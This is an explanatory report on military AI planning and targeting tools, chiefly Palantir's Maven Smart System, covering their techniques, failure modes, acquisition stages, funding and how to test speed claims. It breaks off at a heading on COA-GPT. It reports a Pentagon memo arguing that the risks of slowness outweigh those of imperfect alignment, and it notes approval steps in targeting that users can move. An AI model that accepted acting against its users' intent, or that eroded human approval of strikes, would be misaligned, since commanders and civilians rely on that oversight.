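# Military AI planning tools in combat use: how to judge their readiness, reliability and oversight

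## What AI planning tools do for a military staff

AI planning tools are programs that help a military headquarters decide what its forces should do. They collect reports and sensor data on a shared map, look for targets in imagery, match aircraft and weapons to tasks, and draft plans and orders for officers to review. Most are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. The main example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the American data company Palantir builds. US commands use it to view the battlespace, manage targets and plan operations. US forces used it on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

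Staffs did this work long before they had such software, and they wanted to do it faster. The foreword to *Joint Planning*, the doctrine for planning across the US services, calls for tools that speed up the development, review and refinement of plans.

### How a staff plans without AI

A staff is the group of officers who plan and coordinate for a commander, each covering an area such as intelligence, operations or supply. The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. According to a summary of Army doctrine by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, the staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, analyses and compares them, selects the best and produces an order. A course of action (COA) is one complete option for carrying out the mission, specifying which forces do what, where and when.

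Throughout planning, each officer keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated judgement of one area, such as how much fuel there is, which aircraft can fly or what the enemy seems to be doing. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors become more of a problem as planning continues. For example, a wrong fuel figure at the start ends up in every option the staff builds on it.

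The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires the options, or courses of action, to differ from each other and address all the tasks. The staff then war-games each one against likely enemy responses, which brings out branches (variations in case something changes) and sequels (what to do next). After the commander has chosen, the staff writes the order and then keeps changing it. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in a division, calls a plan "an interim product" and describes daily fragmentary orders, which pass approved changes to the units. Judging a planning tool only by its first draft therefore leaves out part of the staff's work.

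### One strike, step by step

Take an invented case. A commander wants to hit three sites on the same day: a radar near the base, and a bunker and a weapons store farther off. The headquarters has six strike aircraft and one tanker, which can refuel four aircraft in the air that day. The radar takes two aircraft and no refuelling. The store takes two aircraft. The bunker takes four aircraft with bombs, or two with long-range missiles. Every aircraft bound for the bunker or the store has to refuel once. The staff comes up with three options:

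| Course of action | Most aircraft needed at once | Refuellings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs: radar and bunker today, store tomorrow | 6 | 4 | Works, but one site waits a day |
| Two waves: radar and store in the morning, bunker with bombs in the afternoon | 4 | 6 | Fails, because the tanker can refuel only four |
| Missiles: all three sites together, with missiles for the bunker | 6 | 4 | Works if the crews are qualified to fire the missile |

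A staff can do this sum on paper, but planning a real air campaign is much harder. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a 72-hour US planning cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. The first 12 hours go to guidance. From 60 to 36 hours before the flying day, planners develop and rank targets, largely in Excel and PowerPoint. From 48 to 18 hours before, they match weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers to those targets. In the next six hours they write the air tasking order, which gives each aircraft its target, timing, callsign, radio frequencies and refuelling point.

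Planners could use software at nearly every stage. While they develop the targets, it can gather the imagery and reports on the three sites and compare them with the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that it can reliably choose the weapons, which still takes experienced people, but it can show those people which munitions, aircraft and crews are available. They think software is best suited to allocation, where a program given the tanker's limit would reject the two-wave option at once. Software could also fill in most of the order and, if the tanker broke down, work out which other flights had to change.

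Much of this is a proposal. The Air Force has several digital tools, some with AI, for parts of the cycle, but the two researchers found none in open reporting that appeared to manage the whole cycle. They also think data will be harder to get than software. In their example, a program finds two available F-35s and two available pilots for a missile strike, but has no data on whether the pilots are qualified on that missile until someone asks the squadron. The missile option in the table could fail in the same way.

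### Four techniques and how they fail

In these tools, "AI" can mean any of at least four techniques. They fail in different ways, so a good result for one is weak evidence that the others work.

**Data fusion** combines records from many sources, links those that refer to the same thing and shows them on a shared map. It fails when the records are old, missing or wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners who work from separate copies of a target list because of classification rules and poor communications. If one copy is out of date, it may still list a site as a target after that site has moved to the no-strike list. A single shared database removes competing copies, but it also shows any remaining error to everyone at once. Staff may also check less because they assume the system has already checked the data.

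**Computer vision** finds and labels objects in images or video. It does badly on scenes unlike those it was trained on. A model trained on European or winter images may miss tanks in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may struggle with blurred ones. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps, who refined Maven in a series of exercises, saw detection get worse as the weather shifted. They could ask the developers to improve the algorithm. Confidence scores do not solve the problem, because a classifier can report high confidence when it is wrong.

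**Optimisation** searches for the best pairing of assets with tasks under stated limits. It is the most mature of the four for planning, and delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx use it every day, though they don't have to plan for enemy attack. An optimiser accounts only for the information it is given. If the data leaves out pilots' qualifications, it can produce a schedule that the squadron cannot fly.

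A planning tool can also be set to maximise the wrong thing. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) cites the American body count in Vietnam, where units inflated enemy casualties to please their superiors and the total was a poor measure of the enemy's will to fight. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, does not reject metrics, but he argues that morale, surprise and leadership affect the outcome and are hard to measure, so the plan that scores best in a model may not be the best plan.

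**Large language models (LLMs)** are AI models trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise and draft plans. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes company demonstrations in which an analyst asks a chatbot what enemy unit might be present. The chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, then proposes three courses of action (COAs) to send to a commander: an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. Once someone has chosen one, the chatbot generates routes for the troops and assigns jamming equipment.

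The best-known failure of LLMs is hallucination, in which they make fluent but false statements. A model could describe the two-wave strike persuasively and get the refuelling calculation wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that operators generally have no tool that warns them when an output is likely to be wrong. They would give LLMs narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order for release to allies. AI tools can also fail for more mundane reasons. An officer of the US Army's V Corps says in *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) that they need defined inputs, instructions and supporting data that reflect how the unit really operates. Without these, he warns, outputs may be "inconsistent or not actionable".

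A platform feeds the output of one technique into the next. If the vision model mislabels a lorry as a launcher, the error can become a symbol on the map, then a task in the optimiser, then a launcher stated as fact in a briefing. The person who reads the briefing is several steps removed from the doubtful image.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

Maven combines all four. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative to bring AI to the armed forces, and "Maven" often refers to both the wider programme and the platform. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of its information comes from people with a stake in the product.

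The user sees a map that shows feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals, along with the positions of friendly forces. At Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The count does not measure how current or accurate each source is.

Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in the imagery, and a person can confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user then selects the target and compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Each person's role and clearance determine what they can see. Probasco counts this among the system's more useful features because it lets allies work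 on the same platform.

Palantir's documents list six baseline capabilities, and CSIS notes that the list is not exhaustive:

- A shared, current picture of the battlespace
- Tools for keeping track of targets
- Help from AI in preparing and carrying out operations, under the label "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution"
- Automatic detection of objects in imagery
- Machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with partner countries and send it to them
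- Generative AI

These are product categories. "AI-enabled deliberate planning" could mean an optimiser, an LLM that drafts text or a digital form with a few automated fields, so a buyer would have to ask which.

A separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), connects LLMs to Maven's data and functions. CSIS describes three tools in AIP. Maven Threads lets users carry out tasks and analyses with documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have access to the organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build and test LLM-powered functions without writing code. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites BBC interviews in which people familiar with the work said LLMs helped staff identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

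The AI model underneath a planning tool can change while the map looks the same. Maven first ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, until the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on military use. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report from March 2026, cites a source who said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude.

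Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Anthropic's Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) cites BBC sources who describe Claude as embedded in Maven and in military use until about the end of that month. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was listing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones, and said that users who build applications choose among them. Two offices with the same Maven screen may therefore get answers from different models, so any claim about the quality of those answers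 needs a model name and a date.

### Why planning and targeting overlap

Armed forces have traditionally assigned finding targets and planning operations to separate sections, but both jobs require knowing where the enemy is, where friendly forces are and what those forces can reach. Once a platform holds all of that information, choosing an aircraft for a target is already a small piece of planning. CSIS quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describing going from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" to acting on it within one system.

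Stanley seems to use "course of action" more narrowly than planners do. For a single target, the term may mean only pairing one weapon with one aim point. For a division or an air campaign, it means a whole scheme that must cover every task, including supply. A tool may be very good at pairing but untested on whole schemes, so a claim that software "generates courses of action" means little unless it specifies which kind.

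Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the Pentagon is adding logistics, force readiness, budget data and simulation to the platform. One reason for the additions was the Iran war, which showed the need to plan with a 90-day view of munitions stocks.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

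The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. Some air defences have come close to this for decades. Patriot and Aegis, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switch that mode on.

In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, by contrast, algorithms help soldiers find and choose targets, a request goes up the chain of command, and a firing unit acts after approval. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. This is the vendor's own account, but it fits the workflow that outside researchers describe.

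Few steps may still separate a recommendation from action. After a person approves, Maven can automatically send the target data and fire orders to artillery units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that such systems let users redesign workflows, so evaluators need to check where the approval step sits in each installation and who can move it. An approval also doesn't show how much the approver knew. A commander who picks the missile option from a ranked list has made the decision, even if nobody has asked the squadron about its pilots.

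## Finding out how far a tool has got from prototype to production

News reports use "launched", "deployed" and "adopted" for AI planning tools at very different points in their development. A tool described this way can have a contract but no users, or a hundred thousand users but no settled place in the budget. In the US military, a tool goes through six broad stages between first trial and permanent programme. Each stage involves a different decision, usually by a different office. Most of those decisions concern money, security or management, so a tool can reach the last stage without any published evidence that its plans work.

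### What each stage decides

| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Try the tool for a limited time | A unit, laboratory or service | Whether the results hold for other users, data and missions |
| Prototype agreement | Pay a company to build and try a version | A contracting office, on behalf of a sponsor | Whether the product works well enough to buy in quantity |
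| Security authorisation | Accept the risk of running it on a given network | An authorising official | Whether its outputs are correct |
| Limited fielding | Give it to selected units for real work | A command or service | Whether it helps them, and whether it would suit other units |
| Production contract | Buy systems or licences in quantity | A service's acquisition officials | Whether it meets a performance standard, unless the contract sets one |
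| Program of record | Fund and manage it as a lasting programme | Pentagon leaders, with money from Congress | Whether it works in combat |

The stages need not come in this order, so a tool's reaching a late stage doesn't prove that it passed the earlier ones. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or for a function such as transport) was already using the Maven Smart System while the Pentagon was still arranging to make it a program of record.

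**Experiments** are the one stage meant mainly to show how well something works, and they are most useful when a poor result can stop the purchase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a civilian case in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk. The department retired it before production because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

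**Prototype agreements** are often other transaction agreements, which fall largely outside the usual federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon can use them for research, for prototypes and, under certain conditions, for the production that follows. They attract companies that don't normally work for the government, and they are fast. According to Defense One, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said such agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to select a vendor from months to "single-digit days". GAO warns that the agreements also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

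The sums in these announcements are often maximums. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) quotes the Army as saying that the $10 billion in its ten-year agreement with Palantir is a maximum value, "not any specific obligations or commitments". An obligation is money the government has legally committed to spend. The president of Anduril, a defence technology company with a similar $20 billion agreement, said, "There's no money attached to it". To find out what a service has bought, a reader has to look for the individual orders under the agreement.

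**Security authorisation** lets software run on a particular network. An official reviews the security risks, accepts them and grants an authority to operate. Stanley called this step a bottleneck and said the path from an open call for proposals to an authority to operate could take 18 months. The authorisation is not evidence that the software can do a planning task such as counting tankers. The network can also change what the software does, because classified networks severely limit which large language models are available, according to CSIS. A demonstration on an open network may use a model that the classified version lacks.

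**Limited fielding** means that some units use the tool for real work. The Marine Corps started with Maven this way in August 2025, when it gave dozens of units access and training. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, the licence covered only certain commands and only the military's secret-level network. A broader licence took effect on October 1, 2026, and extends to the reserves and any network a Marine may use.

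"Service-wide" describes who may have an account. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps told commands to choose someone to lead the rollout and said an updated implementation plan would follow separately. The service's statement that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit is a better guide to actual use, but that figure combines very different jobs. The Marines had replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so a "user" may be someone who files a daily report and never works on a plan.

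Production is easiest to recognise when the product is hardware. On August 31, 2026, the Army moved its TITAN targeting system into production with two orders totalling $192 million, which included the first eight production systems. The change is harder to see with software. At the conference Defense One covered, Stanley said he would rather pay for a licence than own the software. The developer can keep changing a licensed product throughout the licence period, and no batch of finished units marks the end of the prototype.

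**Program-of-record status** gives a tool formal approval and its own place in the defence budget. It secures funding and management, but it is not a test result. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo on Maven says the status will provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for development and integration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

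The status can still lead to better evidence, because a programme with a stable budget can pay for testing and a named manager can answer for the results. Feinberg's memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, says the designation will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". That is a promise of future testing, so the evidence to ask for is the resulting report.

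### Maven: nine years and several kinds of money

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone footage. The sums given for it since then measure different things, so the increase from one to the next doesn't show a steadily growing price.

| Date | Event | Sum | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System | $480 million | Ceiling |
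| May 2025 | Pentagon raises the ceiling, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Ceiling |
| March 9, 2026 | Feinberg orders program-of-record status by the end of September | None | Management order |
| Fiscal 2027 | Pentagon asks Congress for money for Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Budget request for two systems |

The 2024 award shows how loosely officials can use the word "prototype", since anyone who relied on that label alone would have placed Maven too early on the scale. The Pentagon's contract notice described the work as a Maven Smart System prototype, but the contract allowed the department to expand the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). DefenseScoop calls it an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which agencies use when they don't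 yet know how much they will need or when.

It is also unclear how much of the 2025 figure applies to the platform. DefenseScoop treats the $1.3 billion as the new ceiling for the Maven Smart System, but CSIS says the Pentagon added the platform's work to that contract only in the autumn of 2025, which suggests that the ceiling also covers other Maven work. Neither source gives the amount spent.

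Feinberg's memo gave almost two dozen instructions. One was to move oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that this had to happen within 30 days. All Maven contracts were to move to an existing Army agreement, apparently the $10 billion one with Palantir, and the research and engineering directorate was to take over security authorisation. If the transfer went ahead as ordered, a single chain of command now both runs Maven and accepts its security risks, because the CDAO already reports to that directorate's chief.

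Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt "aggressive" for a programme that had grown so much so quickly. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, but gave no example. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they expected no disruption or had no concerns. Several other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon.

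The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly that it met the deadline. On September 22, eight days before the fiscal year ended, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. Two months later, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) referred to a directive to turn the platform into a program of record but did not say that this had happened. The memo allowed the research and engineering directorate to adjust the timeline if a task would harm delivery to users, so a late transition would not necessarily have violated the order.

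It has also become harder for outsiders to find out who is in charge, although Feinberg's memo promised clear accountability as one of its benefits. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The department says its existing programmes continue unchanged under the new name, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office's website now lists only two leaders. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's programme director, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was.

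Funding for 2027 was also unsettled. The $2.3 billion request covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a separate system for managing battles, so it is not the price of Maven alone. Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget by November, and stopgap funding was due to run out on December 11, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir. Program-of-record status strengthens a funding request, but Congress still has to approve the money.

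None of this has slowed Maven's spread. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, before the Iran war, and more than 100,000 by September. Probasco thinks the system is growing because people like it. That is some evidence that it is useful, since staff officers have little patience for software that slows them down. But leaders were also ordering its expansion and paying for the licences, so the number of users doesn't show how many people chose Maven and how many were told to use it. It also doesn't show how good the plans are.

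### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is closer to a pure planning tool. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the prototype in March 2025. Scale AI leads the work, with Anduril and Microsoft among its partners. The unit planned to give the tool first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, and later to other combatant commands. The unit promoted Thunderforge as a way to plan much faster.

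The announcement showed that the Pentagon had chosen a supplier and that two commands were willing to try the product, but not that either command relied on it or that the tool's plans were feasible. The safest label for Thunderforge is still "prototype" unless the Pentagon or Scale AI can show a follow-on production award, rather than just a plan to expand to more commands.

Prototypes can also end without an announcement. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were among the five commands in Maven's 2024 contract, and the Pentagon is now adding simulation and logistics to Maven. Thunderforge could become part of Maven, compete with it or be abandoned. A buyer should ask both commands which tool they used for their most recent real plan.

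Agent Network, a project built on AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human prompting), is at an earlier stage. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026 to advance battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The tool is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds", according to the headline *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), but no measured result appears to show yet that it can.

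As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of Agent Network being delivered to a command. Work may be going on in secret, but outsiders can confirm only that it was launched. When the CDAO took its new name, Stanley said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." That may be true of Maven, but a statement about the whole office doesn't show how far each tool has got.

### What NATO's and Poland's purchases add

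NATO bought Maven without going through the American stages. Its Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. NATO said it had taken only six months from defining the requirement to acquiring the system, which it expected to start using within 30 days. It did not disclose the price.

NATO could move quickly because it was buying a product that US forces had already used for years. It still had to connect the software to its own data, networks and procedures, and a month is very little time to learn whether that has worked. The announcement is good evidence that NATO had bought the system for operational use, but it contains no test results.

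TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland's five-year agreement, worth about $300 million, followed three years of tests, talks and military exercises. Every command and branch of the Polish armed forces will get access. This longer process gave Poland more opportunity than NATO to find problems before it signed, but whether it found any is not public. The defence minister said there had "never been a more thoroughly analysed agreement". Banner and Backbone reasonably suggests that publishing the analysis would resolve more questions than a press conference.

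These purchases are not independent evidence that Maven is reliable. Poland's minister gave NATO's use of the system as one reason to buy it, and armed forces that fight together benefit from sharing a platform even if a rival product plans better. He also said that no European supplier could match it. That may be right, but the claim needs a comparison on the same tasks to support it.

### The case for speed and what GAO found

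In a memorandum of January 9, 2026 setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. He wanted new commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. He listed security authorisation and testing among the processes that can delay fielding, and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Agent Network was one of the strategy's priority projects.

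Complaints about slow buying are partly justified, and they don't come only from the Pentagon. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that standard contracts can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI. A planning tool that arrives with a two-year-old model may well be worse than what staff can use at home.

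GAO's April 2026 report also shows the problems that haste can cause. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in detail and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements. The sample was too small and too deliberately varied to represent all federal buying. One of the 13 purchases was called Maven, but it was the NGA's computer-vision programme, so the findings apply only indirectly to Palantir's planning platform.

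NGA officials said the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. This is the strongest evidence in the report for defining requirements at the start, since it comes from people who ran the programme and had to fix the problem in later contracts.

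They also struggled with data rights, which determine what the government may do with the data and software it pays for. Even after a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, they said they needed more training on contract terms for AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share the outputs of a damage-assessment model with other agencies because it had not secured certain rights at the start. Without the necessary rights, a military buyer might be unable to give an independent tester the records of what a planning tool recommended, or to move its data to a competing supplier.

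Public descriptions of Palantir's platform don't make clear who holds the rights to it. A Marine Corps message calls it "government-owned, contractor-operated" but also describes it as commercial software that contains Defense Department data and interfaces. Stanley has called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. These descriptions can all be true if the government owns its data and some of the interfaces while Palantir owns the underlying code. A buyer would need to see the contract to know, and should ask specifically who has rights to corrected labels, user logs and any tools staff have built on the platform.

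Continuous evaluation means testing a system repeatedly after purchase, because a model can become less reliable as conditions or the software change. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on this point had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. GAO did not single out Maven here, and it credited the NGA programme with giving several vendors small contracts to try their products before making larger commitments. These trials help the agency choose a supplier but cannot detect a decline in reliability two years later. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies that evaluate a product independently to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use.

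The way an agency buys a tool can rule this out, as FEMA's case again shows. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought a generative AI tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract. That limited the terms it could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the planning features after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

A similar question arises for Maven, because Feinberg's memo moves its contracts to an existing Army agreement. The move could save months of paperwork without weakening officials' ability to demand better performance, provided that each Maven order sets performance measures and gives the government the right to test. If the orders leave those terms out, program-of-record status will have made Maven's funding more secure while leaving officials little contractual means to demand improvements. GAO also found that none of the four agencies had a policy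 requiring officials to record lessons from AI purchases, so agencies are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. The Pentagon agreed to fix this.

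## Checking a claim that planning has become faster

Officials and vendors often promote AI planning tools on speed. Some claim that a tool cuts days of work to seconds, or lets 20 people match a cell of 2,000. Most speed claims lack the details an outsider would need to check them. They also use different measures, such as how long a program takes to write a draft, how many people work in a targeting cell or how many targets a headquarters processes in a day. None of these measures the time a staff needs to produce a plan its commander can use.

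### Five questions to ask

- Which step did someone time? A program may draft an option in seconds while the staff still needs days to collect the data, war-game the option and get it approved. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviews the journalist Katrina Manson, who says Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. The statement is hard to use without knowing which processes.
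- What was the baseline? "Faster" could mean faster than the same staff a year earlier, a different staff in another war or another computer program.
- How much preparation came first? Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, describes a four-day event at which teams compiled doctrine, manuals and references for AI tools to work from, then checked what the tools produced. A stopwatch that ran only while the software was generating text would miss both jobs.
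- Who took the measurement? A vendor's figure may be right, but a buyer needs to see the method behind it.
- Did anyone score the quality? A staff can always plan faster by planning worse.

A small Brazilian experiment shows how much a speed advantage can shrink when the quality of the answers is also compared. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four air force analysts and an AI system took the same ten-question test on doctrine. The analysts averaged 26.5 minutes and the system took 7.1, so it was almost four times as fast. But three of the analysts got every question right, while the system got eight. The fourth analyst also got eight and took 15 minutes, so the system was only about twice as fast as the person who matched its score. The researchers also ran the system in a fast mode instead of the standard mode, which they consider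 essential for auditing its answers.

A test with four people and ten questions can give only a rough result, and answering questions about doctrine is much easier than planning an operation. Still, a reader can see what was lost in gaining the extra speed.

### Why a faster step need not mean a faster plan

Suppose a step takes a share *f* of the total planning time, and software makes that step *s* times faster. The rest of the process, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before, and the step itself now takes *f*/*s*. As a fraction of the old total, the new total is:

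(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole. The model of decision-making behind DASH, the US Air Force's experiments with AI-assisted battle planning, has 13 steps. If all 13 took equally long, making one of them instantaneous would save one-thirteenth of the time, or 7.7%. In a real headquarters, though, one step may take ten times as long as another, so a buyer should ask how long each one took before the software arrived.

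| Share of time the step took | Speed-up of that step | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% (one of 13 equal steps) | Instantaneous | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 10 times | 73% | 27% |
| 36% | Instantaneous | 64% | 36% |
| 40% | 10 times | 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 3.6 times | 64% | 36% |

The formula also helps explain why connecting databases can save more time than a better model. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, saying that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, software that did all the analysis instantly would save only 3% of the time, while software that gathered the data ten times faster would make the whole job almost eight times faster. Cukor was speaking loosely, and about intelligence work rather than planning, but a planning staff that has to phone squadrons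 for pilots' qualifications has a similar problem.

The simple formula tends to overstate the time saved because it leaves out any new work the tool creates, such as preparing inputs and checking outputs. If this work takes more than 7.7% of the old total time, the staff that made one of its 13 steps instantaneous has become slower.

It also assumes that the steps follow one another, which they often don't. In the 72-hour air planning cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, matching aircraft and weapons to targets takes 30 hours, or 42% of the cycle. But planners are still developing targets for the first 12 of those hours. If software did all the matching the moment the target list was final, the staff could start writing the order 18 hours sooner, which is 25% of the cycle. The aircraft still might not take off earlier, because the headquarters issues its orders on a fixed schedule.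 The headquarters could use the 18 hours to work from later intelligence, which would be useful but wouldn't make planning faster.

### Targeting figures: fewer people and more targets

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon). Soldiers practise the whole targeting sequence. They find and identify possible targets, narrow them down to those they may lawfully attack, prioritise these and assign them to firing units. They start with basic simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

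Probasco reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the 2003 cell.

Taken literally, this claim is about manpower. If the corps matched the earlier cell, it did about as well with far fewer people, which doesn't show that targeting became faster. It shows even less about planning, since neither cell's job was to write a campaign plan.

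The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of staff either. The 20 are people in the cell, while the 2,000 seems to include staff who supported it. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during them. It is unclear whether the 20 includes any of these engineers. The earlier cell was also fighting a war, with the satellites, networks and computers of 2003, so the difference can't all be due to Maven.

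Probasco's team worked independently but relied heavily on interviews with people who had used, managed or built the system, plus a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. The study gives no times or error rates, partly because Maven is an operational system and the researchers thought it wrong to publish its details. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco, so the two sources are one piece of evidence.

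Better numbers probably exist. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the project by how efficient targeting had become rather than by software milestones, so he presumably had some measure of efficiency. An official evaluator should ask for it. The corps' often-repeated figure of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour can't be used instead, because Probasco describes it as something Army leaders hope to achieve.

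CSIS cites two other figures from Manson's book on Project Maven: an unnamed NGA official told her that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs added a further fivefold increase. The official may well have had good data, but the estimate is anonymous, and the NGA was assessing its own work because it produced Maven's computer-vision models.

The claim may describe throughput, the amount of work done in a given period, rather than speed. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson as saying that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 afterwards. That is also a fivefold increase, so it could be the same claim in another form. A headquarters can double its daily total by handling twice as many targets at once, even if each one takes as long as before. "Process" is also vague, since it could mean putting a box around a lorry in an image or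 completing a file that an intelligence officer and a lawyer have both reviewed.

The tenfold and fivefold gains probably apply to particular steps in targeting, not to the whole process. For the whole process to be 50 times faster, the product of the two gains, everything the software left unchanged, including human review and approval, could have taken no more than 2% of the original time. The number of strikes on Iran can't settle the matter. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Manson told Hendrix that AI may not be the reason. She also warns that the ability to cross-check targets is declining as the work speeds up, which neither multiplier takes into account.

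### Drafts in seconds: COA-GPT and Omega

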